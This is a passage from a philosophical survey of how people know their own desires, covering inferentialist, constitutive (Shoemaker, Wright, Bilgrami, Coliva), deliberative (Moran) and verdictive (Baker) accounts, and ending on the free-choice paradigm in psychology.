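Lynch (2021), in *Being self-deceived about one's own mental state*, offers inferentialists a better answer. He thinks inferred desires seem remote because Lawlor and others treat promptings as *effects* of a hidden desire. Lynch proposes that they are often *parts* of it. If a wall hides all of a dog except its tail, a passer-by can infer that a dog is there, but she already sees the dog, or at least part of it. Similarly, Katherine's longing and envy may be parts of wanting another child. She still has to infer the rest of the desire, but she already experiences some of it.

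Lynch also uses this idea to answer Moran, who objects that a person who merely infers an attitude is no closer to it than to a stranger's. Lawlor replies that people can know what they want without endorsing it, and Cassam replies that they can both infer a desire and endorse it. Lynch thinks Cassam's reply makes the connection between inferring and endorsing accidental. On his own account, the evidence can connect them. When Katherine lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, she gets evidence that she wants another child, but she is also considering what it would be like to have one and finding something appealing about it.

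Not all promptings work like this. The words "have another" don't indicate what would be good about a second child, and Katherine might hear them much as she would hear someone else's remark. Lynch's answer therefore helps Carruthers, whose account relies heavily on inner speech, less than it helps Lawlor. It also doesn't make the evidence any less ambiguous, since a pang of envy could be part of wanting another child or part of wanting her son's infancy back.

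## Is knowing a desire part of having it?

Lynch suggests that Katherine's pangs may be parts of her desire for another child and not just signs of it. Philosophers who hold constitutive accounts suggest something similar about her knowledge of that desire. If believing that she wants another child were part of wanting one, or the wanting were part of the belief, she would not need an inference or an inner scanner to get from one to the other.

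These accounts combine two claims, which are easiest to judge separately:

Self-intimation is the claim that if someone wants a thing, she believes that she wants it. Authority is the converse claim that if someone believes that she wants a thing, she wants it.

Both claims concern people who are rational and have the concept of wanting. Authority also covers people's sincere statements about their desires.

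Neither claim follows from the other. If Katherine already wanted a second child during the months when she couldn't tell, she is a counterexample to self-intimation. A counterexample to authority would be a man who sincerely but wrongly says he wants to be a father.

Even if self-intimation and authority always held, that would not establish a constitutive account, because two separate things can always accompany each other. Parrott (2017) explains in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* that the connection has to lie in what the states are. A scarlet object must be red, because being red is part of being scarlet. Similarly, if believing that one wants tea were part of wanting it, anyone who wanted tea would believe that they did (self-intimation). If wanting tea were part of believing that one wants it, anyone who believed that they wanted tea would be right (authority). Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism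 about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, names Sydney Shoemaker as the most prominent defender of the view that beliefs about one's own mind partly consist of the states they are about.

We can easily imagine someone who wants to leave her job and doesn't realise it, but it is very hard to imagine a scarlet thing that isn't red. Parrott thinks such differences give us some reason, though not a decisive one, to regard a mental state and the belief about it as separate.

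### Could a rational person be blind to her own desires?

Shoemaker's argument uses an imaginary defect he calls self-blindness. A self-blind woman is as rational as anyone else and understands what wanting is, so she can wonder whether she wants a drink. But she can find out only as other people would, for instance by seeing her hand move towards a glass. He argues that if wanting a drink and believing that one wants it were entirely separate, a rational person could be self-blind. He thinks no rational person could be, so he concludes that the desire and the belief are not entirely separate.

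Shoemaker works the argument out most fully for belief, using a self-blind man called George. Suppose George has good evidence that it is raining, but his behaviour, such as leaving his umbrella at home, suggests that he doesn't believe it. He might then seem entitled to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Since he is rational, he will see that nobody can properly assert this. He will also see that he should answer yes to "Do you believe it's raining?" whenever he would answer yes to "Is it raining?" As Parrott reconstructs the argument, George would ascribe beliefs to himself in exactly the same conditions as everyone else. Nothing he said or did would show that he was self-blind, so Shoemaker sees no reason to think that he is.

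Shoemaker proposes a different test question for desire: "Shall I give you X?" Other things being equal, a rational person who wants X will say yes. Since she knows what "want" means, she will also say yes to "Do you want X?" This fits Jim, who will accept an offer of tea and say that he wants it.

Shoemaker was less confident in an earlier paper, which Lawlor quotes. He could find no general recipe for answering "Tell me some of your desires", whereas an easy way to answer the same question about beliefs is to list some things that are true. He was also troubled by how often people don't want what they judge desirable.

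A set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare discusses whether George would have to avoid any sentences about desire, as he does the one about the rain. "Please close the window, but I don't want you to" is odd, though an assistant might say it when passing on her boss's instructions. Another candidate, in which someone calls a run "most desirable" and adds that she doesn't want to go, isn't odd at all. Ashwell's reluctant runner says much the same. The rules of sensible speech could therefore help a self-blind person less with her desires than they help George with his beliefs.

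Lawlor objects to the test question itself. Suppose someone who could do so asked Katherine, "Shall I give you another child?" Lawlor thinks she would have no answer ready. The question would set off more images and feelings, which she would have to interpret before she could reply. Being rational and knowing what "want" means would not be enough for her to answer.

The question can mislead even when the answer comes easily. Sinclair, who is trying to give up smoking, might refuse a cigarette he badly wants. The diner with the tedious companion accepts an invitation she would rather not have received. Shoemaker's proviso that other things be equal presumably excludes such people. But then they can't use the question to learn what they want until they know whether their answer came from desire or from something else, such as prudence or politeness.

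Even if no rational person could be self-blind, self-intimation wouldn't follow, because people could have many unnoticed desires without being self-blind. A self-blind person can't know *any* of her desires in the ordinary way, whereas Katherine knows at once when she wants a drink and has trouble only with a hard case. The argument doesn't support authority either, because it doesn't address people who imagine desires they lack.

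Parrott also holds that even if self-blindness is impossible, a constitutive account is not the best explanation of why. He proposes that a rational person who can ascribe attitudes to herself must ordinarily take them to depend on her own assessment of reasons. He argues that she can do this only if she has a special first-person way of knowing them. On this account, the attitude and the belief about it can be separate states, which makes it easier to understand how people can be ignorant of or wrong about their desires.

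Others have tried to make self-knowledge part of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Stoljar holds that being rational means being guided by certain rules, one of which is that, given some further conditions, anyone in a conscious state will believe that she is in it. He counts a belief as conscious, in the relevant sense, when the person attends to what she believes. If desires worked the same way, Katherine's case would be hard to explain, because she has been attending to the prospect of a second child for months. Critics of such views, including Cassam, doubt that actual people are rational enough for self-knowledge to be guaranteed.

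### Believing people by default

Crispin Wright's explanation of authority focuses more on listeners. When Jim says he wants tea, Pam takes his word for it. She doesn't suppose he has checked, and it would be odd of her to ask how he knows. *Knowing Our Own Minds* (Wright, Smith and Macdonald 2000) describes a view that Wright finds in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. On this view, people's opinions about their own minds count as better than anyone else's because of a "constitutive principle", not because people are well placed to detect their own mental states. Part of how talk about wanting works is that someone who says she wants tea does want it, unless there is reason to think otherwise.

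A court similarly presumes that a defendant is innocent without first investigating. The presumption settles how everyone should proceed until there is evidence against it, even though it isn't a finding.

Parrott treats Wright as an exception among constitutive theorists. Shoemaker thinks a desire and the belief about it are bound together in a person's mind. Wright's view concerns how people treat each other's statements, so he can allow that the desire and the belief are separate. Wright has recently conceded that the label "constitutive" may be misleading.

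Wright and colleagues describe this authority as defeasible, meaning that something can overturn it. The easy cases are those in which Jim is joking, is new to English and has the wrong word, or has a high fever. The case is harder if he is sincere and clear-headed but lets the tea go cold. Doing so once would show very little, since he might have changed his mind or had to take a phone call. But if he asked for tea every afternoon for a month and never touched it, Pam could reasonably conclude that he wanted something else, perhaps an excuse to stop work. Presumably, the authority no longer holds when doubting a person makes better sense of his conduct as a whole than believing him does.

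This seems right, but it doesn't explain why the default so rarely has to give way. If people made it a rule to trust Jim's horoscope about what he wanted, they would have to make exceptions almost immediately. Trusting Jim's own word requires far fewer exceptions, and it would be surprising if nothing explained the difference. If the explanation is that he has a good way of finding out what he wants, then Pam's trust reflects successful detection after all. Wright takes Wittgenstein to have thought it a mistake to ask for an explanation here, but is not entirely satisfied with that view himself.

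Two other contributors to the same volume look for a middle position. Christopher Peacocke argues that a conscious attitude can itself give someone a reason to ascribe it to herself, without inference or inner observation. Elizabeth Fricker argues that authority can't rest wholly on the rules for using psychological words. Her reason is that if people can ascribe a mental state to themselves without inference, any workable concept of that state must have several criteria. Wanting tea, for example, is connected with drinking it and being satisfied as well as with saying that one wants it, and it seems to be partly an empirical fact that these go together.

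Wright's default is weaker than self-intimation or authority, because it is only what we should assume when there is no contrary evidence. It is therefore compatible with Katherine's uncertainty and Jim's cold tea. Akeel Bilgrami and Annalisa Coliva defend stronger claims by limiting them to certain desires.

### Desires that people answer for

In *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2010), a summary of his 2006 book, Bilgrami argues that the word "desire" is ambiguous. It can mean an urge or tendency, which he calls a disposition, or something a person thinks she ought to do, which he calls a commitment. A desire to smoke a cigarette could be either. If someone has both, Bilgrami counts them as two states.

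One can tell a tendency from a commitment by asking what it would mean if the person didn't act. If a man never smokes, although he has cigarettes and nothing is stopping him, it is doubtful that he has any tendency to smoke. But a man who is committed to giving up smoking may fail repeatedly and still be committed, as long as he is prepared to accept criticism for his lapses and to try to do better.

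Bilgrami draws a quick argument for self-intimation from this. Nobody can try to live up to a commitment without knowing that she has it, so people must know their commitments. For dispositions he needs a longer argument, which extends P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment":

- Strawson held that blaming or resenting someone for an action makes sense only if he acted freely.
- Bilgrami adds that it is justified only if he also knew what he was doing and knew the desires he was acting on.
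- It follows that if a desire leads to an action that others can justly resent, or could do so as things stand, the person knows that he has it.

Suppose a colleague keeps interrupting Pam because he wants to humiliate her. On Bilgrami's view, if she can justly resent him for this, he knows that he wants to humiliate her.

In a review of the book, Lawlor objects that people blame a self-deceived person for her spitefulness, not only for failing to notice the harm she does. Bilgrami replies that people often do this but are not justified. That is hard to accept, because if Pam learned that her colleague had no idea of his motive, she might reasonably go on resenting him and think that he should have noticed it.

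Even if Bilgrami is right about when resentment is justified, his argument would show only which desires people may be blamed for, not that anything about a desire makes its owner aware of it. Pam's colleague could still want to humiliate her without knowing it, and Bilgrami could conclude only that she shouldn't resent him for it.

The argument also leaves open how people come to know their desires. Thomas Baldwin, in comments published with Bilgrami's précis, suggests that responsible action may include a causal process by which desires produce beliefs about those desires. Bilgrami allows that causes are involved but denies that they explain self-knowledge. He points out that a causal mechanism can break down whether or not the person is responsible for what he did.

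Bilgrami claims authority only for commitments. Suppose a woman says that she wants to spend more time with her father. On Bilgrami's view, she means it only if she is prepared to accept criticism when she neglects him and to try to do better. But this is also what it takes to have the commitment, so anything that shows she sincerely believes she has it also shows that she has it.

This is persuasive if "I want to" is something like a vow, but less so if the speaker is trying to report a fact about herself. Katherine might conclude after long thought that she wants another child, and say so. If her sister then reminded her how relieved she looked when a pregnancy test came back negative, Katherine might answer, "Then perhaps I don't." She would be correcting a mistake, not admitting that she had failed to keep a commitment. Her original statement would still have been sincere in the ordinary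 sense, because she believed it.

### Wanting what one judges to be good

Coliva (2004), in *Self-knowledge (But not: "Know Thyself")*, uses the same distinction but gives a different explanation of how people know their commitments. On her account, a person forms a desire of this kind by judging that something would be good to have. For example, someone may want peace in the Middle East because she thinks it would bring stability and remove one cause of terrorism. If she learned she was wrong about this, she ought to give up the desire.

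Coliva accepts that this isn't yet enough for self-knowledge. Someone could judge that peace would be good, explain why, and still not know what to say if asked whether she *wanted* peace. Coliva thinks this person would lack the concept of wanting and would have to be drilled in saying "I want peace" as another way of saying "Peace would be good to have." She couldn't learn the concept by following the rule "If you judge that something would be good, say that you want it", because following it would require her to know what she judged.

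Coliva's account therefore implies a modest form of self-intimation. Someone who has made the judgement that creates a desire, and has learned the words to express it, is *in a position* to say that she wants the thing, even if she never thinks about it. When she says "I want peace", she speaks with authority because her words express that judgement.

Coliva's view is similar to Byrne's rule DES, which also takes a person from thinking something desirable to saying that she wants it. Byrne treats this step as a usually reliable inference, so he can allow that it sometimes goes wrong. Coliva regards it as a conceptual truth that judging something good to have creates a desire for it, in the sense of a commitment. In Ashwell's example of parenthood, a person judges that having children would be valuable but says that she doesn't want any. This case is more awkward for Coliva than for Byrne.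 She seems to have to say that the person does want children, as a commitment, and so that the person's considered statement about her own desires is wrong, which is a strange result for a view meant to defend people's authority about what they want. Coliva could require a stronger judgement, for instance that having children is worth pursuing for this person, all things considered. But the closer the judgement comes to a decision, the more the resulting desire looks like an intention.

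Coliva restricts her claims because self-intimation is plainly false of many desires. A dog that stares at the fridge at lunchtime seems to want food just as much as Coliva's father does when he stares at it, but the dog has no beliefs about what it wants. People may also have unconscious desires, which by definition they don't know about. Coliva classes these desires as dispositions, since nobody forms them by judging that something would be good.

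Coliva's *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*, a summary of a later book, extends the account to states such as present pain, basic emotions like fear, and conscious perceptions. But the only desires it includes are still those based on reasons that the person has assessed or could assess, such as wanting one's children to have demanding but understanding teachers.

A reader asked Coliva whether knowing that one has an attitude such as a desire is part of having it. She replied that there is just one state, which a person can express in two ways. The reader objected that judging that one has an attitude seems to be a separate mental act. Coliva answered that her thesis applies only when people are making up their minds, not when they report an attitude they already have. In her example, she decides to take her son out to lunch and says that she intends to. If she later reasons that she will therefore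 need to find a quiet restaurant, she is presumably relying on memory, which her thesis doesn't cover. Most of what people say about their desires seems to be reporting of this kind, so the thesis applies to much less than it first appears to.

### The man who wants to be reconciled

Suppose a man sincerely says that he wants to reconcile with his brother, but he forgets to return his brother's calls, arrives late whenever they meet, and brings up their old quarrel as soon as the conversation becomes friendly. He seems to be deceiving himself about what he wants. If he is, he is a counterexample to the claim that people have authority about their own desires.

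Bilgrami and Coliva would say that he is in two conflicting states. He is committed to being reconciled, but he is also disposed, without knowing it, to keep the quarrel going. What he says about himself is true because it concerns the commitment. His behaviour shows only that he isn't living up to it. Bilgrami gives this kind of account of a woman who believes that she is healthy but behaves as if she were anxious about her health, and Coliva does so for a jealous wife who says that she believes her husband is faithful but searches his belongings.

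This answer preserves authority by allowing that the man has a desire he doesn't know about, which is consistent with self-intimation as Bilgrami and Coliva restrict it. But Bilgrami must add that the brother can't justly resent the man for wanting to keep the quarrel going, since justified resentment would require the man to know that he wants this. After several ruined dinners, the brother might think his resentment is justified whether or not the man knows.

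The answer does help explain why the man may be ashamed, and phone his brother to apologise, when his wife points out what he has been doing. If he had merely been wrong about what he wanted, he might be surprised, but it would be harder to see why he felt he had let himself down.

But he might shrug and say, "I suppose I never wanted to make up with him." Nobody would infer that he had been lying. Bilgrami must deny that the man ever sincerely believed he wanted to be reconciled, because he was not prepared to do better. In this case, Bilgrami can preserve the man's authority only by refusing to count a belief as sincere unless the commitment comes with it.

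The man who apologises counts as committed because of how he would react if he noticed his failures. Bilgrami allows that this readiness may involve a disposition to try to do better. But people can be wrong about how they would react, so the man could mistakenly believe that he was committed. He might also have the readiness, and therefore the commitment, without realising it. Calvin Normore, who also commented on Bilgrami's book, thinks that he himself has commitments to his family and others that he never undertook, and some that he undertook but doesn't acknowledge.

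In *Self-Knowing Interpreters*, Coliva considers two other ways to deal with self-deception. One is to stipulate that authority doesn't apply to people who are deceiving themselves, which she finds ad hoc. The other is to allow exceptions and claim only that people who judge that they want something usually do want it. This claim is much easier to defend, but Byrne and the defenders of inner sense could agree with it.

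Whether distinguishing commitments from dispositions preserves people's authority about their own desires depends on what we want to know. If the brother asks, "Does he really want to make up with me?", he probably wants to know whether the man would be glad to have him back and whether it is worth inviting him again, not what standard the man holds himself to. The answer depends on the man's dispositions, and his sincere word doesn't settle what those are.

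Bilgrami argues that desires can't simply be dispositions, because a person can always sensibly ask, "I have all these dispositions to do this, but ought I to do it?" But a man can just as sensibly ask, "I'm committed to making up with my brother, but do I want to?" By the same reasoning, wanting isn't simply being committed. Bilgrami could answer that the man is using "want" in its other sense. That is a fair reply, but then first-person authority holds only for wanting in the sense of thinking that one ought to do something, which is close to what Lawlor calls the question of what to want. Lawlor's Katherine was trying to find out what she already wanted, and this defence of authority doesn't address that question.

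### Cravings and whims

Baldwin agrees with Bilgrami that beliefs and intentions are commitments, but he doubts that desires are. It is incoherent to think, "I intend to go to New York but I'm not going to," whereas one can coherently think that one wants another cigarette but isn't going to have one. He suggests that only the desires a person endorses are commitments.

Sinclair doesn't endorse his craving for a cigarette and wouldn't accept criticism for failing to satisfy it. The craving must therefore be a disposition, so neither Bilgrami nor Coliva claims authority for what he says about it. Bilgrami can argue that Sinclair must know about the craving if others can justly blame him for giving in to it, but this doesn't explain how he knows.

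Coliva holds that people know their dispositions only as an observer might. A mother who notices that she is more generous to her daughter than to her son may infer that she prefers her daughter. Sinclair doesn't seem to learn of his craving this way. His colleague would have to notice him glancing at her purse to learn of it, but he needn't notice this himself. Coliva allows that people can also begin such inferences from sensations and feelings that they know directly, which fits Sinclair better. But this is essentially Lawlor's account of how people know their desires, and it leaves the constitutive thesis explaining only how Sinclair knows his feelings.

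Whims are more of a problem for accounts based on commitments. On his way home, Jim feels like taking the path along the canal. He hasn't judged that this would be good, and if he forgets about it by the next corner, he hasn't failed to live up to anything. By Bilgrami's and Coliva's standards, he has no commitment to take the path. The argument from responsibility doesn't help much either, since hardly anybody would have grounds to resent him for taking it. Yet he knows immediately what he feels like doing, without having to interpret his feelings as Katherine does. His desire for tea may be like this too. Commitments don't explain such cases, even though they make it tempting to think that knowing a desire is part of having it.

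## Can deciding or saying what one wants make it true?

Bilgrami and Coliva treat many desires as commitments, and people can take on a commitment by making up their minds. Moran builds his account of self-knowledge on this idea. In one of his examples, a man who has planned a trip to Isfahan concludes that he really wants to put it off until he can stay longer than a week. On Moran's view, the man formed this desire by thinking about the trip and reaching a conclusion, rather than discovering a wish he already had.

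Moran distinguishes two ways of asking "What do I want?" The question is theoretical if a person is trying to discover a fact about herself, and deliberative if she will answer it by deciding. A rational person who wonders whether she wants something ordinarily treats the question as deliberative and asks whether the thing is worth wanting. A traveller who concludes that he should postpone his trip needs no evidence that he wants to, because if that were still open, he wouldn't yet have made up his mind.

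It doesn't follow that people can want whatever they like. Moran thinks a man who used drugs to give himself a desire would be passive towards it, as he would be towards a pain he caused by pinching himself. The traveller's desire depends on his reasons rather than on anything he does to himself, so he can't simply keep it if those reasons no longer hold. Similarly, someone who wants to change jobs will normally stop wanting to if she learns that the new job involves heavier lifting and more toxic air.

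Moran thinks that most of the desires people act on are open to revision through deliberation. He makes an exception for hunger and fatigue, which can simply come over a person. He doesn't think that people reach most of their desires by deliberating. He also regards the link between judging and wanting as a demand of rationality that people sometimes fail to meet.

Moran illustrates the failure with a woman in therapy who is told that she feels betrayed by someone. She believes it because it makes sense of how she has been behaving. But when she asks herself whether this person did betray her, she concludes that they didn't, or she can't tell. She can report the feeling but can't endorse it. Moran says the information "may as well be about some other person", a phrase that Lawlor and Ashwell both quote.

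Moran argues that someone who detected her own attitudes instantly and without error, as if by telepathy, could still be estranged from them. If a man learns from his therapist that he wants revenge, but sees nothing good about it, then for Moran he knows about his desire only as the therapist does, however certain he is. This is where Moran differs most from Byrne. On Byrne's account, people also ask what is desirable, but they do so because it is a reliable way to find out what they want.

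### Wanting without approving

Lawlor objects that Moran has replaced the question of what one wants with the question of what to want. Katherine can set aside whether a second child is feasible or would be good for her son, and still ask whether she wants one. She can ask whether she keeps thinking about a second child because of social pressure or because she wants one. She may need the answer before she can work out what to aim at. Lawlor accepts that knowing one's desires may bring responsibilities, but denies that people have to endorse a desire to know it.

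Moran could reply that he hasn't confused the two questions. He agrees that whether something is worth wanting is a different question from whether a person wants it, and claims only that a rational person can settle the second by settling the first. If Katherine thinks the matter through and must then wait to see whether she wants a child, her desires aren't responding to her judgement. Moran calls this condition familiar, but still an impairment.

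This answers the charge of confusion, but it implies that too many people are impaired. Someone who concludes that a second child would be good, but doesn't want one, needn't have reasoned badly. There are far more good things than anyone could want, and it isn't irrational not to want them all. Lawlor suspects the trouble comes from starting with belief. Once Katherine concludes that it is raining, she has nothing left to find out about whether she believes it.

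Ashwell objects to Moran's account with the example of a desire she disapproves of. She wants to watch another episode of a generic crime drama when she should be working, though she doesn't think it is worth watching. On Moran's account, she is estranged from this desire, just as she would be from an unconscious desire she learned about in therapy. But she would know of the unconscious desire only as a theory about herself, whereas the desire for television doesn't feel like anyone else's, and she feels guilty about having it. She is estranged from it only in the sense that she disapproves of it, and she knows of it as directly as she knows of any desire.

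Moran could point out that her guilt supports part of his account. She feels guilty because she thinks her desire ought to conform to her judgement and doesn't. Ashwell partly agrees. She thinks people can ask whether they ought to have a desire whenever they regard it as their own. But she adds that they often ask only after noticing the desire, so asking can't be how they noticed it.

Moran could also relax what he means by "worth wanting". In a reply to critics that Webber (2016) quotes in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, he describes wanting something *because* it is trivial and disgusting, and still acknowledging the desire as his own. He concludes that people find what they desire worth desiring only in a very broad sense. A crime drama, for example, might be worth wanting because it is diverting. But accounting for the crime drama this way makes Ashwell's cases harder to explain, because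 the broader the sense, the more often people will fail to want what is worth wanting. When Ashwell's alarm rings, she knows there is a good deal to be said for getting up, and she knows that she doesn't want to. The salad on the menu is healthy, and she doesn't want that either.

### What someone must know before deliberating

Webber asks what a person is trying to establish when she considers whether something is desirable. If she is asking whether it would be good, she can't generally learn what she wants this way. A commuter may decide that it would be better to cycle to work and still want to drive, and an employee may know that speaking her mind to her boss would be a bad move and still want to do it. Such cases are too common to count as breakdowns of reason.

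Or she may be asking how attractive the thing is to her. This is more promising, since someone who finds a new job attractive overall probably wants it. But Webber argues that to judge how attractive the job is, she has to consider how much she wants a shorter commute, different colleagues and whatever else it involves. She must already know many of her desires, so deliberation can't be her basic way of knowing what she wants.

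On Moran's theory, her only other source for this knowledge is observing herself. Webber objects that anyone who had observed her equally well could do the same reasoning, so the reasoning wouldn't be distinctively first-personal. He also objects that people can easily misread such evidence. In Jean-Paul Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, Daniel wants to prove that he isn't the sentimental man others take him for, so he sets out to drown his cats in the Seine. At the water's edge, he finds that he can't do it. He had thought about how he behaved towards the cats, but his interpretation left out how strongly he wanted to keep looking after them.

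Webber's alternative also comes from Sartre, who held that people usually experience their desires in how the world looks to them, rather than as forces inside them. To someone who wants to be at work on time, the alarm clock sounds like a demand to get up, and to someone thirsty, a glass of water looks inviting. A man running for a tram attends to the tram, but he can become aware of what he wants by shifting his attention to how the tram appears to him, as something to be caught. Someone wondering whether to change jobs can likewise ask herself whether her commute seems arduous or a day with her colleagues seems inviting, while other people can only ask her or guess how these things seem to her.

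This resembles Ashwell's proposal that people learn what they want from how valuable things appear. But Webber includes demands and obstacles as well as attractions, which helps explain wants that involve no pleasure. The man who hears his alarm as a demand, for example, finds nothing appealing about getting up. Shimamura objects to Ashwell that a question about how things appear is a question about one's own mind. This objection has little force against Webber, who already says that a person has to reflect on her own experience.

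But if Sartre is right about how desires show up, Moran has a reply to Webber. A woman whose commute seems arduous can count this against her present job without first noticing that she wants a shorter commute. Her desire has to influence her deliberation, but she needn't know about it. Webber's argument would then show only that deliberation depends on desires a person already has. That is still awkward for Moran, because it makes the woman less the author of the desire she ends up with.

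Daniel is also a difficult case for Webber, who says that Daniel should have reflected on his desires before forming his plan. Daniel lived with his cats and had every chance to notice their appeal, but his determination to prove himself unsentimental may have kept him from noticing it until he had to let go of the basket.

Another of Sartre's characters, a gambler, has resolved to stop but finds at the gaming tables that his resolution doesn't hold him back. Moran explains that a resolution lasts only as long as a person endorses it, so the gambler can't rely on it to restrain him as a locked door would. Webber says the gambler is tempted because he still wants to gamble. Resolving to stop made it true that he intended to stop, at least for a while, but it didn't remove his desire to play.

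### Putting a feeling into words

Charles Taylor thinks that words, as well as decisions, can change what a person feels and wants. In *Self-interpreting animals* (1985, online 2012), he claims that human beings interpret themselves, and that how someone understands an emotion partly makes it what it is. It "helps shape the emotion", in a phrase that Lawlor quotes. This applies to desires too, because many emotions involve them. Someone who is ashamed, for example, wants to hide. A person also couldn't want her pride back without some grasp of shame, dignity and respect.

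Suppose a student abroad has felt low for weeks and blames it on tiredness. A friend asks whether she might be homesick. The word strikes her as right, and she begins to miss particular people and to look up train times. Her vague low mood now includes a desire for something definite. Taylor's view suggests that her feeling was less definite before she had the word, though one could also say that she was homesick all along and has only now found out.

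But Taylor denies that people can change their emotions at will by giving them different names. A person has to "see-feel" that the description is right. If the student told her mother she was homesick only to please her, saying so wouldn't make her want to go home more.

Moran agrees, and explains the limit by distinguishing describing from believing. Someone can describe a Vermeer as a Rembrandt, perhaps as an exercise, without changing her mind about who painted it. Similarly, a new description of a feeling doesn't change the feeling unless the person believes it. Even then, it doesn't change what she felt before. If someone realises that her guilt is baseless, she may stop feeling guilty, but she did feel guilty until then.

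Moran also points out that some beliefs about oneself make themselves true much more easily than others. A man who thinks he is ambivalent about his work is to that extent ambivalent, because such doubts are part of ambivalence. But he can't become wholehearted by thinking that he is, since that would require him to have no doubts, including ones he hasn't noticed. If this is right, Katherine could make it true that she has mixed feelings about a second child just by concluding that she does, but she couldn't in the same way make it true that she wants one wholeheartedly.

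### Judging what one wants most

Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, is more hopeful about a narrower question, whether someone wants one thing more than another. He argues that such questions often have no answer until the person gives one, and that giving the answer can make it true. In his example, he stands in a record shop holding a CD and wonders for several minutes whether he wants it. He already wants it to some degree, or he wouldn't be holding it. He is trying to tell whether he wants it more than he wants to keep his fifteen dollars.

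The argument begins with what makes one desire stronger than another. Baker thinks it is natural to consider both how strongly each desire moves a person to act and how intensely she feels about it. But one desire can be stronger in motivation and the other in feeling. In his example, a woman would be very happy to find her office clean but has no motivation to clean it. Another cup of coffee would give her hardly any satisfaction, but she goes out in the rain to get one. Baker has no clear intuition about which she wants more, and he doubts that there is any scale for combining motivation and feeling.

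Each is also hard to measure by itself. An advertisement can make someone keener to buy a CD that she will later wish to return. Feelings come in different kinds, such as pride, relief and amusement, which people can compare only roughly. A runner may know that her pride at finishing a marathon is stronger than her pleasure at the chance to watch a mediocre sitcom, but it is hard to see what it would mean for two such feelings to be exactly equal. Baker expects the worst indeterminacy in decisions about careers and children, when people are most likely to ask themselves what they want.

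Some invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose that the woman's desire for a clean office scores 8 for feeling and 2 for motivation, and her desire for coffee scores 2 for feeling and 5 for motivation. Let *w* be the share of a desire's strength that comes from feeling, so that the rest, 1 − *w*, comes from motivation:

> Clean office = 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*
>
> Coffee = 2*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 − 3*w*

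The two are equal when *w* is one third. If feeling counts for more than that, she wants the clean office more, and if it counts for less, she wants the coffee more. If nothing fixes the value of *w*, there is no fact about which she wants more.

Baker borrows an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to explain how a judgement could help. In one example, a law bans vehicles from a park but leaves unclear whether a skateboard counts as one, and a judge rules that it does. She may mean only to report what the law already requires, but police and lawyers will now act on her ruling, and for Hart the law depends partly on how such people behave. Her report therefore helps make itself true. Philosophers call such statements "verdictive". Another example is a referee's ruling that a team has scored.

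Baker thinks that a belief about one's own desires can work in the same way:

1. The strength of a desire depends partly on how a person is disposed to choose.
2. When she judges that she wants one thing more than another, she implicitly judges that it would make more sense for her to pursue it.
3. A rational person tends to bring her plans and motives into line with such judgements, and to use her willpower on their behalf.
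4. Her judgement therefore helps to give her the dispositions that make the desire stronger.

Suppose the woman concludes that she wants a clean office more than she wants coffee, and that reaching this conclusion adds 4 points to her motivation to clean it. The office now scores 6 + 2*w*, which is more than the coffee's 5 − 3*w* whatever the value of *w*, so her judgement has settled which she wants more.

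Not every judgement could make itself true. Suppose her desire to file old receipts scores 1 for feeling and 0 for motivation. If she somehow came to believe that she wanted to do this most, and gained the same 4 points of motivation, the receipts would score 4 − 3*w*. That is always one point less than the coffee, so her belief would be false. Her judgement now also can't make it true that she wanted a clean office more last week, or that she will enjoy it once she has it. If she judges that coffee no longer appeals to her, that may well be false too, since Baker allows that a person's feelings may stay the same after she reaches her verdict.

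Baker allows that people can be wrong about the strength of their desires even when they make the right sort of judgement, because they don't always act on their judgements. Sometimes a belief of this kind starts out false and gradually becomes true as the person plans around it. He thinks that in the ideal case, having the belief is part of having the stronger desire.

People usually feel that they are finding out what they want, which may seem to count against Baker's account, since it sounds like a description of making a decision. Baker thinks his account predicts this feeling. Just as a judge can change the law while trying only to report it, a person can settle what she wants while trying only to discover it. He considers this an advantage over theories on which people shape their desires by acts of will, since falling in love, for example, doesn't feel like a decision.

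He regards his account as compatible with Lawlor's. Katherine can infer from her pangs and daydreams that she wants another child, and her conclusion can then strengthen the desire. But this weakens one of the signs by which Lawlor thinks Katherine can tell that she was right. If Katherine starts to feel hopeful and make plans after concluding that she wants a child, she might not be able to tell whether she identified a desire she already had or whether her conclusion created the hope and the plans.

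Baker also considers an objection that philosophers have raised against David Velleman, who thinks that people form intentions by making predictions about themselves that they then want to fulfil. Suppose God tells you that tomorrow will be wet if you expect it to be wet and dry if you expect it to be dry. You would have no basis for expecting either. Someone who knows that her desires are tied seems to be in the same position. Baker accepts that such a person could break the tie only by forming a belief that her evidence doesn't support. But Baker thinks this situation will seldom arise, because few people know that their desires are indeterminate, and the evidence often seems to them to favour one side.

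That may be good enough for a theory of how people decide, but it is a bigger problem for a theory of self-knowledge, because a belief that turns out true without good evidence looks more like a lucky guess than knowledge. The woman might not know that she wants a clean office until she notices how readily she now picks up the broom.

It is also doubtful whether the judgement changes the kind of wanting that people most often puzzle over, since it mainly affects what she is disposed to do. In Marcus's terms, it may show that she wants a clean office in the sense of intending to have one, without making the prospect any more pleasing. Baker leaves open whether she might also change her feelings by interpreting them. Psychologists have tried to measure whether people like a thing more after choosing it.

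### Does choosing change what people want?

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate how desirable they find various items, such as household goods. Each participant then chooses between two of the items, usually two that she rated about equally, and rates everything again. Participants typically rate the item they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. Researchers call the combined change the "spread". Many explained it by Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel uncomfortable about having given up something attractive and ease the discomfort by thinking more highly of what they chose.

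In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this design can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose someone's settled liking is 7 out of 10 for one poster and 5 for another, but each rating she gives is randomly one point too high or too low. A quarter of the time, she will underrate the first and overrate the second, giving both a 6. The experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose, and she picks the first because she likes it more. When she rates them again, with fresh errors, her ratings will average 7 and 5. The chosen poster seems to have gained a point and the rejected one to have lost a point, but her choice only revealed a preference that didn't show in her first ratings.

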